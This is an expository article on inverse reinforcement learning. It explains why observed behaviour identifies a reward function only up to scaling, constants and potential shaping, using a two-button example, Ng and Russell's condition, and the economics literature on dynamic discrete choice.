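# Why behaviour does not determine a reward function, and why environments with the same structure can call for different conduct

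## Reward functions, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, wants from what it does. This is difficult even in simple cases, such as when a woman walks past an open lift and takes the stairs. She may want the exercise, dislike small spaces, or be avoiding a colleague in the lift. She may even want to take the lift but wrongly believe it is out of order. Someone watching from the lobby would see the same walk in each case. Skalse and Abate (2024) begin from this ambiguity in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they doubt that any method will fully remove it outside very narrow domains.

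Two questions rest on the same few definitions. The first is how much an agent's behaviour reveals about what it wants. The second concerns only the setting. If we know every situation that can arise, every available action and every consequence, but not what the situations mean or how good they are, do we know how to act? We do not, because a two-position switch works the same way whether it controls a reading lamp or a patient's ventilator, but at bedtime the lamp should be off and the ventilator on.

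### Environments, rewards and policies

An *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. It does not specify what is good or bad. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word in almost the same way, to mean a Markov decision process without its reward function. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

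A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action, measuring how good that combination is for the agent or person concerned. Some papers, including *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), let the number depend on the next state as well. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1.

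Rewards arrive at different times, so the model needs an exchange rate between them. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, plays this part: a reward that lies t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value. The long-run reward of a whole sequence of states and actions is therefore

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The *long-run value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected size of this sum when the agent takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

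Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the states that might come next. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but there is exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. In every state, an *optimal policy* takes an action with the highest Q.

*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of optimal. If J(π) is the expected long-run reward of following policy π from the starting state, the regret of π is the highest J that any policy achieves, minus J(π). An optimal policy has zero regret.

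Real decision-makers do not behave like optimal policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal policy will normally pick one action per state with certainty, whereas different people in the same observed state make different choices. Researchers therefore often assume *softmax choice*, in which the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

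π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The positive number β controls how closely the agent's choices follow value. When β is close to zero, the agent picks almost at random, and when β is very large, it chooses almost optimally.

Skalse and colleagues distinguish two versions of this rule. A "Boltzmann-rational" policy puts the ordinary Q from the Bellman equation into the formula, while a "maximal causal entropy" policy uses a "soft" Q, which replaces the maximum over next actions with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). This smoothed maximum accounts for the noise in the agent's later choices.

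Economists and machine-learning researchers derive the soft version from different assumptions. In the economists' account, each person has passing tastes that the observer cannot see and chooses the best action given those tastes. The machine-learning account has no hidden tastes and instead adds to the reward a bonus for keeping the policy random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts lead to identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Such explanations are called *observationally equivalent*.

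### The two-button environment

A small example illustrates most of what follows. An agent starts in state s in front of two buttons. Button a always leads to state x, and button b always leads to state y. In x and y the agent has only one action, which ends the episode in a state worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 2 in state x and 0 everywhere else.

Working backwards gives the values. State x is worth 2, since the agent collects 2 there and nothing afterwards. State y is worth 0. Both lie one step after the button press, so

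Q(s, a) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Q(s, b) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

The optimal policy presses a. An agent that always presses b has a regret of 1.8, and one that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.9. A softmax agent with β = 1 presses a with probability e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 1), or about 86 per cent. Its expected long-run reward is about 1.54, so its regret is about 0.26. The two versions of softmax choice agree here because x and y each have only one action, which leaves nothing to smooth.

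Without the reward, the environment is symmetrical. Each button leads to its own state, and each of those states leads to the end. The only reason to press a rather than b is the reward attached to x.

### Turning the problem round

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function given an environment and a policy, or a record of actions taken under that policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given an environment and a reward function. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem to machine learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng formalised it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had been working on the closely related dynamic discrete choice model since the 1980s. Kang gives examples from both traditions: a labour economist who watches workers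 choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. In each case the data contain states, actions and next states but no rewards, which makes the problem an inverse one.

To infer rewards from actions, the observer has to assume something about how rewards produce actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model, and the literature on irrational agents calls such a map from reward to policy a planner. In a plain-language account of their earlier work, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they name the three models behind most IRL algorithms: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Under all three, the agent does what is best for it, possibly with some noise. None of them fits the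 woman on the stairs who is mistaken about the lift, unless the observer also knows what she believes.

### Why infer a reward at all

If the aim is to have a machine do what a person does, copying the person seems simpler than working out what they want. A program can learn which action the person usually takes in each state. Researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and it is enough for some purposes.

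One reason to go further is that people often cannot write the reward down. Chess has a simple one, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rawat and Rust contrast it with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a formula ready. Similarly, drivers constantly trade speed against comfort and safety. They would struggle to say exactly how much of one they would give up for another, but they can easily demonstrate the result. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, addresses this setting. The difficulty of writing down a reward explains why one would learn from demonstrations, but not why one would want to infer a reward function from them. There are two further reasons for that.

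The first reason to learn the reward rather than copy the behaviour is that circumstances change. Suppose someone swaps the wires in the two-button environment, so that a leads to y and b to x. A program that has copied the agent still presses a, lands in y and collects nothing, while one that has learned that x is worth 2, and has a correct model of the new wiring, presses b and collects the full 1.8. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's argument that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can spoil a copied policy, while the reward carries over. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

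Economists rely on the same argument when they forecast the effects of an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely varied the rate, so past data contain little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. They could not have made that forecast from a summary of how Danes behave under the present tax.

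The second reason is that the demonstrator may not be very good. The softmax agent above presses the wrong button about 14 per cent of the time. A faithful copy repeats these mistakes and earns 1.54 on average. A program that works out the reward and then optimises it presses button a every time and earns 1.8. This gain depends on the observer correctly assuming that the agent pressed b by mistake and not from a taste for variety. The observer cannot establish this from the presses alone.

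Rawat and Rust report that engineers used IRL to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function captures how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. As far as Rawat and Rust know, this is the largest published real-world use of IRL.

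Sometimes the aim is to learn the reward itself, with no machine going to act on it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this as a separate motive from learning a skill from an expert. Amin and Singh give the examples of a psychologist studying what drives a mouse and a marketer studying visitors to a website. Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer who only wants good imitation can accept an inferred reward that misdescribes the demonstrator, provided it helps with imitation. The psychologist needs a reward that describes the demonstrator accurately, as does anyone who plans to use the reward in an environment very different from the one that produced the data.

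### What it means to identify a reward

Whether IRL can meet the stricter standard is a question about identification, a term from econometrics. Basse and Bojinov (2020) write in *A general theory of identification* that the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined "identifiability" in 1949 and insisted on separating two kinds of difficulty. One arises because a finite sample varies by chance, and the other limits "inference even from an infinite number of observations".

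*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives a definition of identification that applies directly to IRL. A quantity is identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the kind one has would determine it uniquely. Basse and Bojinov express the same idea in terms of maps, calling a quantity identifiable when no two of its possible values lead to the same observations. For example, someone who knows only that the square of a number is 4 cannot tell whether the number is 2 or −2. Measuring the square more precisely would not help, but knowing that the number is positive would.

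Lewbel's history of the subject describes a case from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright examined pig iron data that seemed to show buyers demanding more as the price rose. Wright realised that the points traced the supply curve, because demand had shifted from year to year and each shift had produced another point on that curve. More data of the same kind would have shown the supply curve more precisely but would never have revealed the demand curve.

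In IRL, unlimited observation of an agent in one environment can reveal at most its exact policy in the states it visits. Theorists usually take that policy as given, which sets aside the error in estimating it. In the two-button environment, an observer who does not know that the softmax agent presses button a 86 per cent of the time would have to estimate the figure. After 100 presses the estimate will typically be off by three or four percentage points, and after 10,000 by about a third of a point. This estimation error is Koopmans's first difficulty, and enough observation can make it as small as needed.

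Suppose the observer knows the exact figure and knows that the agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1. A different agent might get a reward of 1.8 for pressing button a and 0 for everything else, including reaching x. Its long-run values are again 1.8 for a and 0 for b, so it also presses a 86 per cent of the time, and no number of presses will distinguish it from the agent that wants to reach x. Rawat and Rust ask whether one can invert the map from rewards, beliefs and discount factor to a policy. Counting suggests that one cannot do so here, because the policy contains only one free number, the probability of pressing a, while the reward function contains four, one for each button and one each for x and y.

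The reward in this example is at best *partially identifiable*, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of candidates but do not single one out. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do next. Either reward is good enough for predicting more presses of the same two buttons. But once the electrician swaps the wires, the agent that wants x moves mostly to button b, while the agent that enjoys the button stays mostly with a. An observer who had settled on the wrong reward would do no better in the new environment than a program that had copied the earlier presses. Even a million more observations before the rewiring would not distinguish the two agents, but a few afterwards would.

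## Why optimal behaviour fits many reward functions

Suppose the agent in the two-button environment never makes a mistake and presses a every time, and the observer knows its policy, the wiring and the discount factor exactly. This is the most favourable case for an observer who assumes optimal behaviour, but many different reward functions still fit what the observer knows.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function from optimal decisions. They credit Russell, who posed the problem for rewards in general, with noticing that it has no unique answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell then worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal.

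### The reward that fits everything

If a reward function gives 0 for every action in every state, every policy has a total reward of 0, so every policy is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 10 whatever the agent does. An observer who assumes only that the agent is optimal can therefore never rule out that it is indifferent to everything.

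Even a long run of presses of a does not show that an agent has a preference, because optimality leaves open how an agent breaks ties. An indifferent agent that always presses a out of habit is also optimal. The run would be strong evidence of a preference if we also assumed that an indifferent agent chooses by tossing a coin, since a hundred presses of a in a row would then occur less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

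The problem also arises in practice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a program searching for a reward that fits the behaviour may return a constant one, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

### Ng and Russell's condition

To describe all the fitting rewards, Ng and Russell assumed that the reward, R(s), depends only on the state and that the policy takes the same action, a1, in every state. The second assumption doesn't limit the result, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that the agent's choice is always called a1.

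Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let R be the column of rewards, and V the column of long-run values of always taking a1. With the action fixed, the Bellman equation becomes

V = R + γP_a1 V, which gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.

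The policy is optimal exactly when the agent could not gain in any state by switching to another action once and then going back to a1. For each state s and each other action a, that means

R(s) + γ(P_a1 V)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s)

The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels, and so does γ. The lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same point: P_a1 V must be at least P_a V in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

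(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every component, for every other action a

At the right of the formula, R lists the reward of each state. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, which counts the agent's expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted, so multiplying it by R gives each state's long-run value. The difference P_a1 − P_a is the change in the probability of each next state when the agent chooses a1 instead of a. For each state, the full product therefore gives the average value of the states a1 leads to minus the average value of the states a leads to. If these differences are all strictly positive, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

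In the two-button environment, button a corresponds to a1. The buttons differ only in state s, where a leads to x and b leads to y, so the condition reduces to R(x) ≥ R(y), which is all the observer can learn about rewards on states.

If rewards can depend on the action too, the immediate rewards no longer cancel. Pressing a is then optimal whenever

R(s, a) + 0.9R(x) ≥ R(s, b) + 0.9R(y)

where R(x) and R(y) are the rewards for the single action available in x and in y. Very different agents satisfy this inequality. The table describes three of them. Its last column gives their best choice if someone installs a third button that ends the episode immediately, with a reward of 0.

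| Reward (0 where not listed) | Value of a | Value of b | Best choice with a third button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in x | 1.8 | 0 | a |
| −2 in y | 0 | −1.8 | a or the third button |
| −2 in x and −5 for pressing b | −1.8 | −5 | the third button |

Suppose three agents each have only two buttons, a, which leads to x, and b, which leads to y. The first agent wants to reach x, and the second wants to avoid y. The third dislikes x but accepts it because b gives it an electric shock. All three press a every time.

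### A cone of fitting rewards

Each part of the condition requires some weighted sum of the rewards to be at least zero. If two reward functions meet such a requirement, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is still a convex cone when states and actions vary continuously.

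Closure under scaling means that optimal choices show the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength. An agent that slightly prefers x to y presses the same button as one whose preference is a million times stronger. With more than two buttons, even the order is incomplete, because the observer learns only that the chosen button is at least as good as each of the others, not how the others compare. Closure under addition means that motives that each fit the behaviour also fit it when combined, so an agent that both wants x and fears y fits the data as well as an agent with either motive alone.

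Kim and colleagues show geometrically how large the cone can be. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Together, these points form a solid with flat sides and corners. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy is optimal for it if no point of the solid lies further in that direction than the policy's own point. The same corner can be furthest in many directions. In the two-button environment, the solid is a line segment with "always a" at one end and "always b" at the other. Always pressing a is optimal for every direction that points more towards the "always a" end than the other, which is half of all possible reward functions.

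A formula in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generates every member of the cone for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(s, a)

V can assign any number to each state, and that number becomes the state's long-run value. C is a penalty that is zero for the action the agent takes and zero or more for every other action. For example, setting V to 1.8 in s, 2 in x and 0 in y, with a penalty of 1.8 on button b, recovers the true reward in the two-button environment.

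The formula has one free number for each state and one for each action not taken, which is as many as the reward function has. Observing an optimal agent therefore shows only that the penalties are not negative, and does not determine any of these numbers.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal as an equally plausible candidate for the true one. They also define a set for demonstrators who may fall short of the best policy by up to a known amount. Allowing for such mistakes is more realistic, but it can only add candidates.

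### Differences in units and differences in motive

Some of these candidates differ only in scale, like prices in dollars and the same prices in cents. To separate such cases from the rest, Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, regardless of the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

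For rewards on states, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each always gives an equivalent reward. Multiplication scales the value of every policy by the same factor, and a constant c raises every value by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant must also be added to the state in which an episode ends. Otherwise, an agent that gained 1 for each step before the end would have a reason to delay it.

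Amin and Singh also prove that, for rewards on states, no other changes are harmless in every environment. They can therefore give each reward function a standard form by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by the range. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If rewards may also depend on the next state, potential shaping is harmless too. It adds to the reward the discounted value of some function at the next state and subtracts the function's value at the present one.

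Amin and Singh call ambiguity about a reward function's scale and constants *representational*. They also put the constant reward in this category, because no series of experiments can exclude it. But the constant reward is not equivalent to the true reward, and a machine that planned with it could do anything. They therefore require a correct answer only when the agent is not indifferent. This assumes that the agent has preferences, which is a mild assumption for anyone with a reason to study them.

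The remaining ambiguity is *experimental*, meaning that the agent has never faced a choice that would distinguish the candidate reward functions. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square labelled x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through it when a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit its behaviour in that maze, but they can predict different behaviour once someone moves the walls.

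Only experimental ambiguity can make a machine act wrongly on a reward it has inferred from an agent with real preferences. If the machine has the right reward in the wrong units, it will find the right policy in any new environment. If it has mistaken the agent that dreads the shock for the one that wants x, it will keep pressing a after someone installs the third button, even though the agent would rather leave. Units matter if someone adds the inferred reward to another, such as a second person's, because the scale then determines whose wishes prevail. Amin and Singh reduce experimental ambiguity by observing the agent in several environments.

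### Picking one reward

Someone who needs a single reward function but can observe only one environment has to choose one from the cone. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the fitting reward with the largest total margin, adding up how much the observed action beats the next best in each state. Doubling a reward doubles its margin, so the search needs a limit on the size of rewards. Ng and Russell also preferred simple rewards, so they subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most rewards to zero. As The Gradient explains, this makes the choice a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

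This excludes the zero reward whenever another reward has a margin large enough to outweigh its penalty. What it selects instead depends on choices that have nothing to do with the agent. Take the two-button environment again, limit every reward to between −2 and 2, and apply the rule to rewards on buttons as well as states. Each unit of reward for pressing a adds 1 to the margin, while each unit in x adds only 0.9, because it arrives a step later. There are three possible results:

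- If λ is below 0.9, the rule gives 2 for pressing a, 2 in x, −2 for pressing b and −2 in y.
- If λ is between 0.9 and 1, only the button rewards survive, simply because they arrive sooner.
- If λ is above 1, the result is the zero reward.

None of these settings recovers the true reward, which is 2 in x and 0 elsewhere. The selected rewards also transfer poorly. After the electrician swaps the wires, the first gives a value of 0.2 for pressing a and −0.2 for pressing b, so a machine using it still presses a and lands in y. The second also ranks a above b, and the third ranks them equally.

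Ng and Russell's original rule, for rewards on states alone, does better here. With a small penalty, it assigns a reward of 2 to x and −2 to y. These rewards are enough to find x after the rewiring, although they include an unfounded dislike of y. The rule does better because it assumes that the agent does not care about buttons, which could not be inferred from the presses.

Amin and Singh tested a rule of this kind in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes with ten settings of λ, each time inferring the rewards from the agent's full policy in one maze. Even the best combination of maze and λ, which they chose by comparing the results with the true rewards, had an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. The agent's behaviour contained no noise that could explain this error.

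A large margin is evidence for a reward only if agents tend to have rewards with large margins, and simplicity is evidence only if agents tend to have simple rewards. One agent's behaviour in one environment cannot support either generalisation, because every reward in the cone fits that behaviour perfectly. Some purposes do not require identifying the reward. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's reward, even if it never finds that reward, but this guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstration.

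*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that averaging over all the fitting rewards, instead of picking one, still requires a choice about how to weight them. A common choice is to treat every reward function within fixed limits as equally likely, but this can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the agent. Suppose a third button, c, leads to y, just as b does, and each of the five rewards is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Button a then has about a 38 per cent chance of being the best choice, and b and c have about 31 per cent each. Lazzati and Metelli suggest weighting the rewards so that every policy that always takes the same action in a given state starts out equally likely. They offer this as a way to decide when there is no further information, and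 do not claim that it reveals the expert's true reward.

Among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse. If the baseline is worse, this outside information rules out every constant reward, because a constant reward would score the two policies equally. It does not establish how much worse the baseline is, so choosing the largest advantage is still a convention, and several rewards may tie for it.

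## What noisy choices reveal, and what they leave open

An agent that always presses a shows that it values a at least as highly as b, but not how much more it values a. An agent that sometimes presses b reveals more, provided the observer knows the rule relating the frequency of these lapses to the difference in value between a and b. Softmax choice is one such rule.

### From an order to a measurement

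Take the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

In the two-button environment with β = 1, the agent presses a about six times as often as b. The logarithm of the exact ratio is 1.8, which is the difference between the two long-run values. If x were worth 0.2 instead of 2, the agent would press a only 54 per cent of the time.

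For an optimal agent, the observer learned only that R(s, a) + 0.9R(x) is at least R(s, b) + 0.9R(y). The softmax agent's choices turn this inequality into an equation:

R(s, a) + 0.9R(x) − R(s, b) − 0.9R(y) = 1.8

A constant reward no longer fits, because it makes the left side 0 and predicts that the agent will press each button half the time. For this reason, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) objects to the habit of using the constant reward to suggest that nobody can ever identify a reward.

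Choices show the strength of a preference only relative to the noise, because an agent with rewards twice as large and a β half as large chooses each option with the same probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of fixing the noise level at 1 and expressing rewards in those units. Comparing two people's rewards on this scale assumes that both choose equally noisily.

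The agent must also lapse often enough for the observer to count the lapses. If x were worth 20, the agent would press b about once in 66 million attempts. An observer who saw 10,000 presses of a and none of b could conclude only that the difference in value was probably more than 8.

From here on, β is 1 and Q is the soft version. The soft value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). With this notation, the softmax rule becomes

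log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

### The economists' route to the same model

In the economists' version, the hidden tastes are temporary shocks to the reward of each action. Rawat and Rust recount that in 1987 Rust extended an earlier model of this kind from one-off choices to decisions with future consequences, such as when to replace a bus engine. He assumed that the shocks were independent and followed a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The best action then changes from one occasion to the next, and each action is best with exactly its softmax probability. In the two-button environment, the person presses b whenever its shock exceeds the shock for a by more than 1.8, which happens 14 per cent of the time.

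In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the log ratio to calculate differences in long-run value directly from choice frequencies, so they didn't have to solve the person's whole planning problem again for every reward they tried. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out how much about the reward remains unknown after that calculation. Kang credits them with the main theorem below, which Cao and colleagues later proved in the language of inverse reinforcement learning.

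A machine that always presses a does better than the person if the person's lapses are mistakes, but worse if they are responses to hidden shocks, because the person then chose correctly every time. With the shocks included, the person's choices are worth about 1.95 on average, while always pressing a is worth 1.8, since the shocks average zero for each button.

### One free number for each state

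With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the reward function contains |S||A| numbers. The policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The difference is |S|, one for each state. A maze with 100 squares and four moves per square has 400 rewards, but a complete record of the agent's policy gives only 300 equations. In the two-button environment, four rewards and one free probability leave three numbers open, one each for s, x and y. The end state does not add a fourth, because its value is fixed at 0.

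Potential shaping accounts for all of this freedom. Let h assign any number to each state, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E averages over the states that may follow action a in state s. The change works like a loan. The agent receives a discounted advance on the next state's h and repays it on arrival, so no choice of route makes a lasting profit. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that such a change preserves the optimal policies. Kang gives a short proof for softmax choice:

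1. Guess that the new long-run values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s).
2. If so, every action in the next state s′ loses the same amount, h(s′), and the soft value of that state becomes V′(s′) = V(s′) − h(s′).
3. Put this into the Bellman equation for the new reward. The right side is R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[h(s′)]. The two terms with γE[h(s′)] cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − h(s), as guessed.

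The Bellman equation has only one solution, so the guess is correct. The values of all the actions in a state have fallen by the same amount, so the differences between them are unchanged and the agent chooses with the same probabilities as before.

The converse says that no other changes to the reward preserve the policy. By the softmax rule, Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Every reward that fits the policy must therefore satisfy

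R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

If two rewards fit the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the term log π(a | s). The rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping, with h equal to the difference between their soft values. Cao and colleagues also prove that behaviour does not constrain V. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy.

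The simplest choice is V = 0 in every state, which gives R(s, a) = log π(a | s), so the logarithm of the policy is always a reward that fits the behaviour. In the two-button environment, this reward is −0.15 for pressing a, −1.95 for pressing b and 0 in both x and y. It describes an agent that dislikes pressing either button, b more than a, and does not care where they lead.

This construction works for any policy that gives every action some chance, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent follows the softmax rule. The construction also produces a fitting reward for a faulty relay that closes circuit a 86 per cent of the time. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still returns a definite reward when the assumed model of choice is wrong, but that reward need not be the one that drives the agent.

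*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward, the policy and h may all change from one step to the next. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous states and actions. They prove that, from a given starting point, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. When there are finitely many states and actions, a softmax agent tries every action in every state it can reach, so these pairs all lie in states it cannot reach. For example, an observer learns nothing about the reward in a room behind a locked door, and still won't know it when the door is unlocked.

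### Swapping the wires

If h is 2 in x and 0 elsewhere, shaping the true reward with h moves all of it from x to button a, so pressing a now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This *twin reward* is the reward of the earlier agent that simply enjoys pressing a. Other values of h(x) move more or less of the reward from the state to the button. The table lists four of these rewards, with the long-run value of each button after the electrician swaps the wires.

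| h(x) | Reward for pressing a | Reward in x | Presses of a before the swap | Value of a after the swap | Value of b after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | 0 | 2 | 86% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 86% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 (twin reward) | 1.8 | 0 | 86% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | −1 | 86% | 2.7 | −0.9 |

After the swap, a machine that optimises the twin still presses a. Its regret under the true reward is 1.8, the largest possible in this environment. The last row describes an agent that dislikes x, so noisy choices do not even determine whether the agent likes reaching x.

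This is consistent with the earlier result that potential shaping is harmless in every environment, because that result concerns rewards that may depend on the next state. If the twin gave a reward of 1.8 for *moving from s to x*, the reward would still depend on reaching x after the rewiring, and the machine would switch to b. The twin in the table instead gives 1.8 for *pressing a*, because γE[h(s′)] was calculated from the old transitions and then attached to the button. As long as a always leads to x, the observer cannot tell these two rewards apart.

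The ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies is the same under every fitting reward. For example, always pressing a is worth 1.8 and always pressing b is worth 0 under the true reward. Under the log-policy reward, they are worth −0.15 and −1.95, so the difference is still 1.8. Under the same conditions, the observer can also predict what the agent will do after someone removes one of several options. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons under new transitions or a new discount factor generally need further assumptions.

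### Anchor actions

The usual assumption in economics is that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*. This supplies |S| facts for |S| unknown numbers. Call the anchor action a₀ and its known reward R₀(s). Rearranging the equation for fitting rewards gives

V(s) = R₀(s) − log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)]

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. The observer knows everything here except V. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for an agent that takes a₀ every time, so it has exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the equation for fitting rewards gives the reward of every other action.

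Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because the observer can fit any softmax policy whatever rewards the anchors have. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Both descriptions are accurate. The assumption is dangerous because every anchor fits the data equally well, so an observer can't use the data to detect a wrong one.

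Setting the anchors to zero for convenience can produce the wrong reward function. Suppose an observer of the two-button agent assigns a reward of 0 to pressing b and to the only action in each of x and y. The values of x and y are then 0, and the value of s is −log π(b | s), or 1.95. The reward for pressing a comes out as −0.15 + 1.95 = 1.8, so the observer has recovered the twin. The observer's mistake was assigning 0 at x, where the true reward is 2, but the calculation carries the error back one step, where it appears as a reward for pressing a.

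Anchors are more credible when the agent can choose to stop. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and can stop after any instalment. Lee and colleagues assume that stopping gives zero reward and leads to no further states, so every state has an anchor. If x had offered a second button that ended the episode for a known reward of 0, the two-button agent's choices there would have shown that staying was worth 2.

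Van der Laan and colleagues show that the known quantity can be the average reward in each state under some fixed way of choosing, instead of the reward of a single action. A researcher could estimate this average from separate records that include rewards, so that the anchor is based on evidence rather than convention.

### Rewards on states only

The observer might instead assume that the agent cares only about where it is, not what it does. The rewards for pressing a and b are then equal and cancel, leaving 0.9(R(x) − R(y)) = 1.8. The observer learns that the reward at x is 2 higher than at y, and correctly predicts that the agent will switch to b after the rewiring.

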